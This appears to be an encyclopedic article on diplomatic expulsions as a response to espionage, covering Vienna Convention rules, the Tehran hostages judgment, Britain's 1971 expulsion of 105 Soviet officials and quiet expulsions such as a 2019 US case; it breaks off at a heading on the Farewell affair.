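# Diplomatic expulsions as a response to espionage, from 1971 to AI model theft

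## How a state expels another state's officials

In a diplomatic expulsion, a state makes another state's official leave its territory. It can do this by declaring a named official persona non grata, cutting the number of staff a foreign embassy may keep, or refusing to let an official back in after a trip home. Governments expel officials most often in response to espionage, but also to protest against interference in their politics. *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions* (Riehle, 2023) counts over 1,500 Soviet officials, most of them intelligence officers, expelled by at least 79 countries between 1946 and 1991. The count is based on press reports, declassified records and State Department bulletins, so the true total is higher by an unknown number of cases that governments kept secret.

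The state that loses officials usually expels some in return. An expulsion and the reply to it are called a round, and a reply that expels the same number of people is called a matched reply. Expulsion is harder to use against hacking, because a state that copies secrets, such as the files that make up an AI model, over a network may have no officer in the victim's capital who can be expelled.

The law comes from the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961). The convention had 193 parties in July 2024, according to *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic Premises* (2025), a restatement of the law as the United States applies it. In the convention, the sending state is the one that owns the embassy, and the receiving state, or host, is the one where the embassy stands.

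### Why spies work from embassies

An intelligence officer has official cover when posted abroad as a diplomat, trade official or other state employee. The Soviet or Russian intelligence station inside an embassy is called the residency, and its chief is the resident. A deep-cover officer instead lives abroad under a false identity, with no visible tie to his or her own state. The host state can put a deep-cover officer on trial if it catches one.

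An embassy offers an intelligence officer several things that a false identity cannot. Under Article 3 of the convention, one function of a mission is "ascertaining by all lawful means conditions and developments" in the host country, so a diplomat has an accepted reason to ask questions. Under Article 7 the sending state chooses its own staff, and needs the host's prior approval only for the ambassador and, if the host asks, for military attachés. The host's police may not enter the building without the consent of the head of mission (Article 22) or touch its archives (Article 24). The embassy may send messages in cipher, and the host may not open or detain the diplomatic bag, which carries official papers under seal (Article 27). The negotiators gave up an earlier custom that let a host challenge a suspect bag, after which the sending state had to submit it to inspection or take it back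 unopened, as the legal scholar Eileen Denza explains in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, her 2009 note for the United Nations.

Intelligence officers also use many cover jobs outside the diplomatic list. The expelled Soviet officials in Riehle's data included interpreters, security guards and maintenance workers, as well as employees of the airline Aeroflot, trading companies and Soviet newspapers. Host governments know about this practice. According to *The Costs of Weaponizing Russian and Western Diplomatic Expulsions*, a 2021 commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, governments generally tolerate intelligence officers in embassies until one breaks the law and the host decides to act.

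### Immunity rules out prosecution

Article 29 makes a diplomat's person inviolable, so the host may not arrest or detain him. Article 31 gives him immunity from the host's criminal courts, with no exception for serious crimes, and frees him from any duty to testify. Article 37 gives clerks and technicians the same protection from criminal proceedings. The embassy's drivers and cleaners have immunity only for acts in the course of their duties. Citizens of the host country who work for the embassy have only the immunity the host chooses to grant them.

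Article 41 still requires everyone with immunity to respect the host's laws and stay out of its internal affairs, and it forbids using the embassy in ways incompatible with a mission's functions. Local courts cannot enforce these duties against a diplomat. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities with commentaries* (1958), from which governments negotiated the convention, state that the host must respect a diplomat's immunity even if he breaches these duties.

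Only the sending state can waive a diplomat's immunity, and under Article 32 the waiver must be express. The United States asks for a waiver whenever a prosecutor would otherwise bring charges, and in serious cases it requires the person to leave if the other state refuses. Riehle writes that states never waive immunity for espionage. This is because the officer was doing what his government sent him to do. The host can still try people who helped him. In Britain, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Diplomatic Immunity and Diplomatic Premises* confirms that a diplomat's accomplices may face charges even if he keeps his immunity. In a typical spy case, then, the local recruit may go to prison while the officer who ran him is expelled.

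Diplomatic immunity holds even in cases far worse than spying. In 1984 a shot from the Libyan mission in London killed a policewoman. Britain broke off diplomatic relations, and Denza recounts that everyone inside the building left England under immunity.

### Article 9 and Article 11

The host can also have the officer removed under Article 9 of the convention, by notifying the sending state "at any time and without having to explain its decision" that he is persona non grata, an unwelcome person. For clerks, drivers and other staff without diplomatic rank, the phrase is "not acceptable". The sending state must then recall the person or end his work at the mission. If it does not do so within a reasonable period, the host may stop recognising him as a member of the mission, and his immunity ends. The host may also reject someone before he arrives.

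The 1958 draft did not specify whether a host state had to give reasons for an expulsion. The International Law Commission explained in its commentary that this omission left the matter to the host's discretion. The final treaty explicitly allowed the host to give no reasons.

Under Article 11, if two states have not agreed on the size of a mission, the host may require the other to keep it "within limits considered by it to be reasonable and normal", taking into account local conditions and the mission's needs. This is the legal basis for a ceiling, the maximum number of officials a host allows another state to keep on its territory. A ceiling figured in the 1985 exchange between Britain and the Soviet Union. Parity is a stricter rule that allows two states to keep equal numbers of officials in each other's country.

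The negotiators also gave the host more control over the size of a mission. The International Law Commission's draft let the host refuse a size "exceeding what is reasonable and normal". The Commission conceded that these criteria were vague. It wanted the host to seek an agreement first, and it expected a court or arbitrator to apply the test if the two governments could not agree. The final text added the words "considered by it", which make the host the first judge of what is reasonable.

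Article 47 forbids a host to discriminate between states, but reciprocity allows it to apply a rule restrictively to a state that applies the same rule restrictively to the host's own mission. A government can rely on this exception when it limits the size of another state's mission in response to a similar limit on its own. It hardly needs the exception to answer an expulsion with another, since Article 9 already lets it remove any member of a mission without giving a reason.

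### The Tehran hostages judgment

The leading judicial statement on these rules comes from a case the United States brought against Iran, a host state that had ignored them. On 4 November 1979 militants occupied the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, and Iran's government then endorsed the seizure. Iranian officials justified it by citing American crimes against Iran, and Iranian statements alleged that the embassy was a base for espionage.

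Iran did not appear before the International Court of Justice (1980) and filed no evidence, so the judges made no finding on whether the embassy had spied. They held that proof of spying would not have helped Iran, because diplomatic law has its own remedies for such abuse. Article 9 lets a host declare a diplomat persona non grata without explanation. The Court said no explanation is required because a host may find it hard to prove an abuse, or even to tell where lawful reporting ends and espionage begins. If abuses grow serious, the host has a "more radical remedy": it can break off relations and close the mission. Iran had used neither remedy before the attack. The Court found by thirteen votes to two that Iran had violated its obligations and was still violating them.

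The judgment describes diplomatic law as a "self-contained régime" that sets out both diplomats' privileges and the means of dealing with their abuse. A host state may briefly arrest a diplomat to stop an assault or other crime in progress, but it may not go outside that regime to punish him. The judges called the means of dealing with abuse "entirely efficacious", reasoning that a person about to lose his immunity will leave at once in his own interest. This is convincing about one person's departure, but the sending state can still replace him with another intelligence officer.

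### Consulates and international organisations

Consular officers, who handle visas and help their own citizens, come under a separate Vienna Convention of 1963. Its Article 23 likewise lets the host remove them without giving reasons, but they have less immunity than diplomats. According to the City of St. Paul's *Diplomatic Immunity*, the authorities may detain a career consular officer before trial for a grave crime if a judge orders it, and the officer is immune from criminal courts only for acts in the exercise of consular functions. A court decides which acts those are. An intelligence officer in a consulate therefore risks prosecution, unlike a colleague in the embassy.

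Officials at the United Nations deal with the organisation rather than the country that hosts it. The International Law Commission left such relations out of its draft because special conventions governed most organisations, so the terms on which a host may remove someone depend on those agreements. Riehle found that Soviet officials had been expelled from the United Nations secretariat, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Cocoa Organization. An organisation can also act for itself. In 2018, according to the Peace Palace Library (2018), NATO cut the Russian mission accredited to it from 30 people to 20.

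### The choices that size an expulsion

A government that has decided to expel somebody still has most of its decisions to make. In an invented example, Belmark keeps 80 officials in Arvenia, Arvenia keeps 40 in Belmark, and Arvenia has just caught a Belmark attaché paying a civil servant for documents.

| Choice | Legal position | What Arvenia does |
|---|---|---|
| How many people | No minimum or maximum in Article 9 | It expels ten officials. |
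| Which people | Anyone on the staff, including the ambassador | It picks eight suspected intelligence officers and two clerks, and spares the ambassador. |
| Stated ground | No reason necessary | It cites "activities incompatible with diplomatic status", the customary formula. |
| Publicity | No rule; a quiet expulsion, without any announcement, is equally lawful | It gives the press the number and withholds the names. |
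| Notice period | A "reasonable period" | It allows seven days. |
| Replacements | Free choice of staff under Article 7, subject to Articles 9 and 11 | It lowers Belmark's ceiling from 80 to 70, so the ten posts disappear. |
| Buildings | Offices outside the embassy's own town need the host's consent (Article 12) | It withdraws consent for Belmark's trade office on the coast. |
| Local staff | The host keeps jurisdiction over its own citizens but must not unduly hinder the mission | It bars Arvenians from new jobs at the embassy, so diplomats do more of their own driving and translating. |
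| Allies | Each state decides for itself under Article 9 | Two friendly governments expel three Belmark officials each. |

The effect of an expulsion depends partly on whether Arvenia also limits the size of Belmark's mission. If Arvenia expels ten officials and lets Belmark replace them, Belmark loses some months of work and ten officers whose faces Arvenia now knows. If Arvenia also lowers the ceiling on staff numbers, Belmark loses an eighth of its mission for as long as the ceiling lasts. Arvenia could reach a similar result more slowly by refusing visas to successors, since Belmark's right to choose its staff does not exempt them from visa rules. If Arvenia demanded parity at its own level of 40, Belmark would have to withdraw 40 people in all, most of whom Arvenia had never accused of anything.

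The notice period also determines when immunity ends. A diplomat finishing an ordinary posting generally has about 30 days to leave the United States with immunity intact. After a declaration under Article 9, the State Department typically sets its own deadline, and anyone who stays past it loses immunity.

### Why only retaliation limits the number

Article 9 does not require expulsions to be proportionate, and such a requirement would be hard to add, because a host that need not state its reason cannot be held to a number of expulsions that fits the reason. Article 11 does have a standard, but the host applies it in the first instance. General international law does not require proportionality here either. It requires countermeasures to be proportionate to the injury, but a state takes a countermeasure only when it answers a wrong by breaking an obligation of its own, and expelling a diplomat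 breaks no obligation. Expulsion is a form of retorsion, which is conduct that is unfriendly but lawful. A United Nations drafting paper on the responsibility of states places retorsion, including limits on normal diplomatic relations, outside the rules on countermeasures.

A state that expels diplomats may see its own expelled in return. Every state both sends and receives diplomats, and Denza describes a state's representatives abroad as "in a sense hostages" who may suffer if that state breaks the rules. She was writing about immunity, but expulsions carry a similar risk. During the Cold War, Riehle notes, a country that expelled Soviet intelligence officers expected to lose an equal number of officials in Moscow, some of them its own intelligence officers, and had to decide whether the removal was worth the loss. CSIS says fear of such retaliation is why governments are usually careful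 about expulsions.

This restraint is uneven, because a matched expulsion does more damage to the smaller embassy. If Arvenia expels ten of Belmark's 80 officials and Belmark expels ten of Arvenia's 40, Arvenia loses a quarter of its embassy and Belmark an eighth. If Arvenia expelled 40, a matched reply would empty its embassy. A state with little at stake in the other capital has less to fear. Andrew Jordan, whose 2018 dissertation Riehle cites, argues that expulsions become more valuable to the weaker state in an unequal pair. Riehle finds that this fits many small states in the Cold War, though not always the exchanges between the superpowers. In 1972 a new right-wing government in Bolivia made the Soviet Union withdraw 119 officials from La Paz, leaving fewer than ten.

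No rule requires a state to expel the same number of officials in return. Belmark may send home one Arvenian or all 40, and Arvenia may then expel more.

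## Britain removes 105 Soviet officials, 1971

On 24 September 1971 the British government gave 90 Soviet officials two weeks to leave the country and refused to let another 15, who were abroad, come back. The government had planned this for months under the name Operation FOOT. *The Guardian* described the order at the time as unprecedented in size and scope. The Soviet Union expelled five people in response. It could not have matched the British number even by expelling all 39 British diplomats in Moscow.

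The Foreign Office decided in 1997 to publish its papers on the affair before the usual thirty years had passed (Jury 1997, *Foreign Office opens secret files on the Cold War spies*). Historians rely largely on those papers to explain how ministers chose the date and the number of officials to remove.

### How the Soviet staff in London grew

By 1971 the Soviet Union had about 550 officials in Britain, far more than in any other European country, according to the Military Intelligence Museum's *1971 Operation FOOT*. They worked in the embassy, the Trade Delegation, the Moscow Narodny Bank and other offices. Britain had more Soviet officials than the United States did, not counting the Soviet delegation to the United Nations.

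Harold Wilson's Labour government had made cover jobs safer in 1965 by signing an agreement that gave immunity to all Soviet diplomatic staff. Erkul (2024), in *Foot Operasyonu*, takes this from Geraint Hughes's *'Giving the Russians a Bloody Nose'* (2006), the article on which most later accounts draw. Two serious spy cases followed. Frank Bossard, who worked on guided weapons at the Ministry of Aviation, received a 21-year prison sentence in 1965. Douglas Britten, a Royal Air Force technician who had sold communications secrets to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, received the same sentence in 1968.

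After the Britten case the government capped the embassy's staff, at 150 according to a *Time* report that Erkul cites. The Soviet Union got round the cap by employing officials' wives and by adding people, including intelligence officers, to the Trade Delegation and other offices that the cap did not cover. Trade between the two countries did not grow in step with the delegation.

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, could no longer keep watch on so many people. George Walden, who joined the Foreign Office's Soviet desk in 1970, found that following one Soviet officer took nine MI5 staff. Expelling officers one at a time did not help either. In *Espionage In The UK*, Hollingsworth quotes Walden as recalling that whenever Britain expelled a KGB man, Moscow expelled a Briton, sent another KGB man to London and carried on as before. The Soviet Union could keep this up for longer because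 it had about five times as many people in London as Britain had in Moscow.

### MI5's campaign and the letters to Gromyko

MI5 had wanted a mass expulsion for years. *The later Cold War*, Andrew's short history for MI5's website, describes its long campaign to persuade successive governments. The Foreign Office opposed the idea for much of that time because it expected Moscow to make life harder for the British embassy there. Hollingsworth, however, describes Foreign Office officials pressing reluctant ministers to act in 1970 and 1971. Both accounts can be right if the Foreign Office changed its mind in between. Walden was one of the officials who pushed for the change, after reading files which showed that Britain had admitted known KGB officers on the assumption that MI5 would watch them.

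Edward Heath's Conservatives had replaced Harold Wilson's government in June 1970, and 1440 Review's *Britain and the Cold War* (2022) partly attributes the decision to Heath's wish to look tougher than Wilson, whom he disliked. Erkul gives some reason to doubt this. In his account, Heath had no plan for a mass expulsion until MI5 told him how many Soviet intelligence officers were in Britain, and he had been hoping to visit the Soviet Union in April 1971.

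The new government first tried to settle the matter privately. When the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, came to London in October 1970, the foreign secretary, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, complained to him about espionage and gave him figures. Gromyko replied that the figures could not be true "because the Soviet Union has no spies", and asked for the complaint in writing. Douglas-Home sent it on 3 December and wrote again on 4 August 1971, but got no answer to either letter.

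Hollingsworth says the British never expected Moscow to withdraw its officers quietly. The letters were still useful, because the government could later show that it had asked in private for almost a year. Hughes counts Moscow's silence among the causes of the expulsion, along with national security and British resentment at the abuse of diplomatic privileges.

### Choosing the number and the date

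Senior officials met at the Foreign Office on 25 May 1971 to hear the head of MI5, Sir Martin Furnival Jones, make the case for expulsions. He said that over fifteen years the KGB had penetrated the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence, the army, the air force, the Labour Party and the Board of Trade, and that at least thirty to forty Soviet officers were running agents in government or industry. He admitted that it was "difficult to say exactly how much damage was being done", and proposed removing at least 100 KGB officers.

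The officials worried about how Moscow would respond. Sir Burke Trend, the cabinet secretary, asked whether it would switch to deep-cover officers. Furnival Jones thought this unlikely to work because they were much harder to run and could not recruit agents themselves. Trend concluded that the best time to act would be while Parliament was in recess.

On 17 June Heath told Parliament that the government would make a statement about reducing the number of foreign spies, which put some public pressure on his ministers and himself. On 30 July Douglas-Home and Reginald Maudling, the home secretary, sent him a top secret memorandum. They estimated that there were at least 120 Soviet intelligence officers in Britain, and possibly more than 200, and proposed to remove about 100.

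They also advised waiting. Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over the status of Berlin, and Heath thought that an expulsion during the talks would give Moscow an excuse to walk out. He did not want Britain to be the country that damaged détente, the easing of tension between East and West. According to the FBI file behind MuckRock's *A counterintelligence success years in the making*, he approved the plan in early August and the government aimed to carry it out in October.

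### What Oleg Lyalin contributed

Oleg Lyalin was a KGB officer who planned sabotage for wartime while working under cover at the Trade Delegation as a buyer of knitwear and woollen socks. From the spring of 1971 he was also an agent of MI5.

Accounts of Lyalin's recruitment conflict. Hollingsworth writes that MI5 discovered his affair with his secretary during routine surveillance and persuaded him to cooperate. Erkul repeats a version in which MI5 blackmailed him. According to the FBI's record, Lyalin approached the British himself in the third week of April. He was unhappy in London and offered information if Britain would declare him persona non grata, so that the KGB would praise him and bring him home, where he could divorce his wife. The FBI's record is the oldest of these accounts, but its information came from British officials, who had little reason to tell an ally about blackmail.

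Lyalin's secret work ended with a drunk-driving arrest, which newspapers dated to either 30 August or 1 September. The KGB ordered him back to Moscow, and he defected with his secretary. The Foreign Office devoted much of its 24 September statement to him, and *The Guardian* called him the catalyst for the expulsions. The FBI's head of counter-espionage believed Lyalin's defection was their only cause. These accounts gave rise to a simple story that his arrest had exposed 105 spies.

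MuckRock disputes the story that Lyalin's defection caused the expulsion. A British official told the FBI that the expulsion had been "under consideration for several years", and ministers had approved it weeks before Lyalin's arrest. This shows that the defection was not the cause, but it does not settle how much Lyalin had contributed before he defected, because both the May meeting and the July memorandum came after he had begun to talk. Better evidence on that question comes from 1970, when Douglas-Home gave Gromyko figures six months before Lyalin approached anyone. Erkul's sources add that MI5 already suspected most of the people Lyalin named.

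Lyalin therefore seems to have confirmed a list that MI5 had largely drawn up. He also gave ministers a more alarming reason to act by describing KGB plans to land sabotage teams in Britain, flood the London Underground and spread poison gas in the tunnels under Whitehall. Hollingsworth says the British thought these plans somewhat fantastical, while MuckRock reports that officials found "no reason to doubt" him. His evidence probably still helped persuade politicians who had resisted MI5's case when it consisted mostly of numbers.

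Lyalin's defection clearly did change the date of the expulsions. The government had meant to act in October, possibly with him on the list so that he could go home and keep working for Britain. Once he had defected, there was nothing to gain by waiting. At about the same time, a naval officer, David Bingham, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. The four powers had signed the Berlin agreement on 3 September, which removed the main reason for delay.

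### The order and the "falling ceiling"

Heath met the ministers and officials concerned on 21 September. They recognised that Moscow might retaliate and that trade might suffer, but saw no alternative. Three days later Sir Denis Greenhill, the Foreign Office's senior civil servant, summoned Ivan Ippolitov, who was running the Soviet embassy in the ambassador's absence. Greenhill handed him one list of 90 names and another of 15. Ippolitov, whom Hollingsworth identifies as a KGB man himself, read them and said, "Very drastic measures!"

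Greenhill added that Britain would not let the Soviet staff in London grow again and would answer any reprisals with more expulsions. Foreign Office officials called the limit on numbers a "falling ceiling". It started at the number of staff left after the expulsion, roughly 445 if the total had been 550, and would fall each time Britain expelled someone else for spying, because Moscow could not replace them. This was meant to end the cycle that Walden had described, in which a successor soon replaced each expelled officer.

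The new ceiling also applied to Soviet officials in London generally, whereas the 1968 cap had covered only the embassy. The government combined the ceiling with a policy of refusing visas to known intelligence officers. The policy was still in force in 1975, when the government turned down two senior officials whom Moscow wanted to post to the embassy.

Britain gave the list of 105 to its allies, who refused visas to people on it. But a writer named Rees pointed out in 1972 that two of the expelled officials had already turned up in posts in the Far East, and that others might travel under new names.

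Britain had not warned the United States. The British ambassador in Washington told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that a press leak had forced London to act before it could do so. Kissinger was furious and believed that the British had deliberately hidden the plan. According to Erkul, London feared that the United States would object for the sake of détente, which supports Kissinger's view. A leak might explain the lack of warning on the last morning, but not during the four months before it.

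### Soviet threats and the Soviet reply

For the next two weeks the Soviet Union tried to have the order withdrawn. Sir Brian Barder, then a first secretary at the embassy in Moscow, told a 1999 seminar of former diplomats that every evening a deputy foreign minister summoned the new ambassador, Sir John Killick, and threatened worse consequences than the night before if Britain went ahead (Institute of Contemporary British History, *The Role of HM Embassy in Moscow*, 2002).

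Some of the Soviet threats were probably for show. The day after the order, Barder asked Viktor Louis, a journalist who passed on officially approved messages, whether he should start packing. Louis called back the following day to say that Barder would be staying. Soviet officials had apparently settled at least part of their expulsion list while still making threats.

The Soviet Union replied in October. *'Face-saving' expulsions*, an NZPA-Reuter dispatch sent from Moscow on 10 October, gives the details released by the British embassy. Four diplomats and a businessman had fourteen days to leave, ten former members of the embassy could not return to the Soviet Union, and three businessmen about to travel there lost their visas. Other accounts give different numbers, mostly because they leave out some of these 18 people. *British-Russian thaw*, an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The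 Press* in February 1972, gives the same total as Reuter.

| Account | Had to leave | Barred, or lost a visa |
|---|---|---|
| NZPA-Reuter | 4 diplomats, 1 businessman | 10 former embassy staff, 3 businessmen |
| *British-Russian thaw* | 4 embassy staff, 1 businessman | 13 people |
| Military Intelligence Museum | 4 embassy staff | 10 former embassy staff |
| Hollingsworth | 4 embassy staff, 1 businessman | Not given |
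| Erkul | 18 people, including 4 diplomats | Not given |

The Soviet measures thus affected 18 people, but only five had to leave, so Erkul's statement that Moscow expelled all 18 is wrong. Ten were former staff who no longer had jobs in Moscow to lose, including Professor Alec Nove of Glasgow University, who had worked at the embassy in the mid-1950s. These former staff are not comparable to the 15 Soviet officials whom Britain shut out, who held current posts and valid re-entry visas.

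Two of the four diplomats were the last members of the section that studied Soviet internal politics. One was a lecturer from Birmingham University who had arrived a month earlier. Barder thought removing them was a mistake from the Soviet point of view, because these specialists had some sympathy for Russian history and culture, though none for the Soviet system.

Moscow also cancelled a visit by Douglas-Home, a trip to London by its trade minister and a meeting on scientific and commercial cooperation. It did not say publicly how many Britons the measures affected, and it tried to keep its own people from learning how many Soviet officials had been expelled. NZPA-Reuter reported that foreign observers in Moscow generally thought the Kremlin had done the minimum needed to save face.

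According to Barder, the Soviet authorities then went beyond their published reply and stopped answering visa applications for new embassy staff, so nobody replaced the Britons who went home when their postings ended. The embassy lost all its security guards, so diplomats took turns on night duty and had much less time to travel. This lasted "about a year or more", and Barder thought it did the embassy more harm than the four expulsions.

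### Why Moscow replied with so little

The small size of the British embassy explains why Moscow did not send home 105 Britons, but not why it expelled only four diplomats when it could have expelled twenty. Britain had removed about 19 per cent of the Soviet officials in the country, while the Soviet Union removed about 10 per cent of the British diplomats in Moscow. The comparison is rough because the British total of 39 counts only diplomats, but it suggests that Moscow held back even allowing for the smaller British presence.

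Martin Nicholson, a British diplomat involved in the operation, suggested a better reason. The Soviet Union gained more from its people in an open city like London than Britain did from its people in Moscow, so it had more to lose if the expulsions continued, as Britain had threatened. Heath's other options included cutting Soviet staff further, ending the immunity of the trade delegation and tightening travel limits.

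Several accounts say that Britain also held back names. An official told *Time* that it had kept some known officers off the list as a "second strike" capability. Other writers say that Douglas-Home privately warned Gromyko of evidence against 200 more people. That figure is hard to believe, because the government's July memorandum had estimated a total of between 120 and a little over 200 intelligence officers, so removing 105 would have left between 15 and about 100. A smaller reserve list is plausible, and since a host state need not prove its case, Moscow could not rely on Britain running out of evidence.

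Observers at the time favoured Soviet interest in détente as the explanation for Moscow's response. Moscow wanted a conference on European security, and *British-Russian thaw* suggested that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, feared it would not happen without British support. Soviet actions fit this explanation. Moscow left alone the diplomats who handled political relations, and on 30 September, six days after the British order, it signed an agreement with the United States on preventing accidental nuclear war. However, outsiders inferred these motives from Soviet behaviour, which does not prove what the leaders were thinking.

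Hollingsworth reports that years later Ippolitov called a British diplomat from a public telephone at Heathrow and told him that the Soviet foreign ministry had minded the expulsions less than the British feared, because the KGB had left so little room in the embassy for real diplomats. If this second-hand account of one man's remark is right, the ministry may have had little wish to fight for the KGB.

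The fear of losing more officers in London seems the strongest of these explanations, since it would have applied even without a conference to protect. Détente probably influenced which people Moscow chose. British officials had foreseen much of this, and Prospect's *Glasnost at the FCO* calls their forecast of the Soviet response "impressively accurate".

### How long relations stayed cold

The Soviet ambassador stayed away from London for four months and returned in early January 1972. Killick wrote in March that business relations had begun to feel something like normal, according to *Ostpolitik or Westpolitik* (Deighton, 1998), a review of the published Foreign Office papers. The visa dispute lasted until at least the autumn. When Douglas-Home made his postponed visit to the Soviet Union in 1973, relations were largely back to normal, although Heath never went to Moscow as prime minister.

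At a 1999 seminar, Killick said that the expulsion had "no fundamental effect" on relations and that trade recovered quickly. Barder agreed about relations but said the expulsion had affected the embassy, which worked short of staff for a year. The few dozen Britons in Moscow bore most of the diplomatic consequences.

### Whether 105 was proportionate

No legal rule required the number of officials removed to be proportionate, so the question is whether it made sense as policy. Deighton writes that, on the face of it, the British seem to have overreacted. She points out that the government soon wanted to calm things down, that the timing risked making it look like an enemy of détente, and that the published papers do not show how much Britain was spying in the Soviet Union.

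The number looks more reasonable given the problem MI5 had described. If the lower estimate of 120 Soviet officers was about right, following them all at once would have taken more than 1,000 people, at nine watchers for each officer. After the expulsion of 105, following the remaining 15 would have taken 135. But on the higher estimate of 200, 95 officers would have remained, and MI5 would still have been unable to follow them all.

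Britain had also tried smaller measures, including single expulsions, a cap on the embassy's size and two letters, but these had failed. Douglas-Home told Parliament on 18 October that the purpose of the removals was to correct a situation "which had become intolerable for our national security" (Hansard, 1971). He presented them as a way to end a threat and did not claim that they matched a particular injury.

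Furnival Jones could not say how much damage the Soviet officers were causing, and Walden said much the same. The government therefore chose the number by counting suspected officers. Hollingsworth reports that a few of the 105 were genuine diplomats, and that one official excused this with Stalin's remark about splinters flying when wood is chopped. The expulsion was proportionate to the size of the Soviet intelligence presence, as far as MI5 could measure it, but nobody could have shown that it was proportionate to what those people had stolen.

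Foreign Office officials concluded that Britain should have acted sooner. One paper that Deighton quotes warns that things "must never again be allowed to develop" to the point where an expulsion on this scale was necessary.

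## Quiet and public expulsions, and France's removal of 47 Soviet officials in 1983

Britain wanted its 1971 expulsions to be public, but many other governments removed Soviet officials without announcing it. Riehle's Cold War count cannot include the cases that stayed secret. It covers people barred from returning as well as those ordered out, but it omits several mass expulsions for which nobody published a number, such as Congo's removal of the entire Soviet embassy staff in 1963.

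### Why governments expelled Soviet officials

Riehle identifies four reasons for expulsion. Some expulsions followed a coup or a change of alliance. Ghana sent home 22 embassy officials and over 200 technicians and advisers in 1966, after a coup that the CIA had sponsored. At least 25 countries expelled Soviets for interfering in their politics. Bangladesh, for example, ordered out 18 diplomats in November 1983, the day after violent demonstrations. Information from defectors and agents inside the Soviet services led to over 200 expulsions, beginning with the 17 officials whom Canada removed in 1946 on information from the defector Igor Gouzenko. Espionage cases were the most frequent reason, but each usually led to the expulsion of only one or two Soviets.

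These reasons overlap. Riehle classifies France's 1983 expulsion under defectors and agents because an agent supplied the names, although the French government gave espionage as its reason.

The U.S. State Department began publishing yearly surveys of expulsions in 1982, partly to counter Soviet propaganda. The totals below come from its *Expulsions of Soviet Officials Worldwide, 1986* (1987). Those for 1970 to 1980 are approximate.

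| 1970–79 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 116 | 27 | 49 | 135 | 19 | 57 | 19 |

Riehle also regards 1983 as the worst year of the Cold War for the Soviet Union, but he counts over 200 officials expelled from 26 countries. The State Department counted 135 expelled from 21 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Grenada accounts for part of the difference. Riehle includes it among four countries that each expelled 19 or more people that year, but the State Department does not list it as an expelling country.

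Other figures in the State Department's table are also too low. The department counted 88 expulsions in the Western Hemisphere during the 1970s, although Bolivia alone expelled 119 people in 1972. Its figure for 1986 omits 75 people whom the United States removed by cutting the size of Soviet missions. The department warned that the true totals were higher, because many governments preferred not to publicise expulsions.

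### What silence buys

A quiet expulsion is kept from the public and other governments, but the sending state knows about it because it has to bring its official home.

The clearest evidence of how often quiet expulsions happened is the *State Department Report on Applying the Principles of Equivalence and Reciprocity* (1984), a secret draft that U.S. officials wrote for Congress. It lists 94 Soviet officials removed from the United States between 1946 and 1983. A footnote puts the number of unannounced removals at 25, though Riehle, who used the same document, gives 24. All 25 dated from 1967 or later, and the yearly figures add up to 48 removals in that period. By the footnote's count, quiet expulsions were about a quarter of the whole list but more than half of the cases since 1967.

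Riehle gives two reasons for keeping an expulsion quiet. One is to protect the operation that caught the officer. A public account might help the other service work out whether surveillance, a double agent or one of its own people had exposed him. The other is to avoid political repercussions. A government whose diplomat has been publicly accused of spying may look weak if it does nothing, but it can let the matter drop without embarrassment if the public never hears of the case.

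American experience gives some support to this second reason. The State Department's 1984 draft concluded that the Soviet Union was less likely to retaliate when there was hard evidence and the case was not publicised. In 1980 the United States removed seven Soviet officials, six of them secretly, and the department lists no Americans expelled from the Soviet Union that year. In 1983 the United States removed four Soviet officials and Moscow expelled three Americans.

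These numbers are small, and the comparison is imperfect. The American total includes officials who left before the United States could expel them and others it refused to readmit. Washington may also have kept quiet in cases where Moscow had little wish for a dispute anyway.

### What silence costs

A quiet expulsion may leave other countries unaware that an official is a spy. Riehle found at least 17 Soviet officers who appeared in a new country after another had expelled them. Dmitriy Dyakonov was expelled from Argentina in 1959, Brazil in 1963 and Mexico in 1971. The later hosts either had not heard about the earlier expulsions or had decided to ignore them.

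Publicity does not always solve this problem. France published the names of the 47 officials it removed in 1983, and one of them, Yuriy Churyanov, later worked in Zaire until that country expelled him in 1987. A government can also warn its allies privately. In 1959 the CIA compiled a list of exposed Soviet officials, which was translated into French, presumably for friendly services. Publication mainly helps countries outside such arrangements. By 1988 the State Department's surveys had listed 367 names, including some duplicates.

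A government also gets no political credit for an expulsion the public has not heard about. The United States wanted that credit because Soviet propaganda constantly accused it of spying, and public expulsions let it point to Soviet spying in return.

Governments sometimes publicise only part of an expulsion. For about a third of the officials in Riehle's public cases, they announced a number but no names. Belgium planned to keep its 1971 removal of Soviet officials secret, and when the news leaked, the government withheld the names. In 2018 the Dutch government waited months before revealing that it had sent home four Russian officers. Australia announced in 2023 that it had broken up a spy network and expelled Russian officials over the previous six months, without saying how many.

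### The Virginia base case of 2019

The United States quietly expelled two Chinese embassy officials in 2019. That September, the officials and their wives had driven up to the entrance of a base near Norfolk, Virginia, that housed special operations forces. The guard saw that they had no permission to enter and told them to go through the gate, turn round and leave. But they drove on and evaded the military personnel pursuing them until fire trucks blocked the road, according to Business Recorder's *US expelled two Chinese diplomats on spying claims*. American officials believed that at least one of the diplomats was an intelligence officer under diplomatic cover.

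The United States expelled both men that autumn. Neither government had publicly acknowledged this when the *New York Times* reported it in December, according to Axios's 2019 summary of the story. The previous known case was in 1987, when the FBI caught a Chinese diplomat trying to accept what he thought were secret documents in a Washington restaurant. The resulting expulsions were the first of Chinese diplomats since the two countries established normal relations in 1979, according to the *New York Times* article *China Protests U.S. Expulsion of 2 Diplomats Accused of Spying*.

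China's diplomats had complained privately to the State Department about the 2019 expulsions, and Beijing protested publicly once they were reported. A foreign ministry spokesman, Geng Shuang, called the accusations "seriously contrary to the facts" and urged Washington to revoke its decision, the American television station KVIA reported. Some embassy officials still insisted in private that their colleagues had made an innocent mistake. The two governments were in a trade dispute and had announced a limited deal on tariffs two days before the story appeared. Both therefore had a reason to avoid a public quarrel that autumn, though no official said this was why they had kept the expulsions quiet.

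### Farewell and the Soviet search for Western technology

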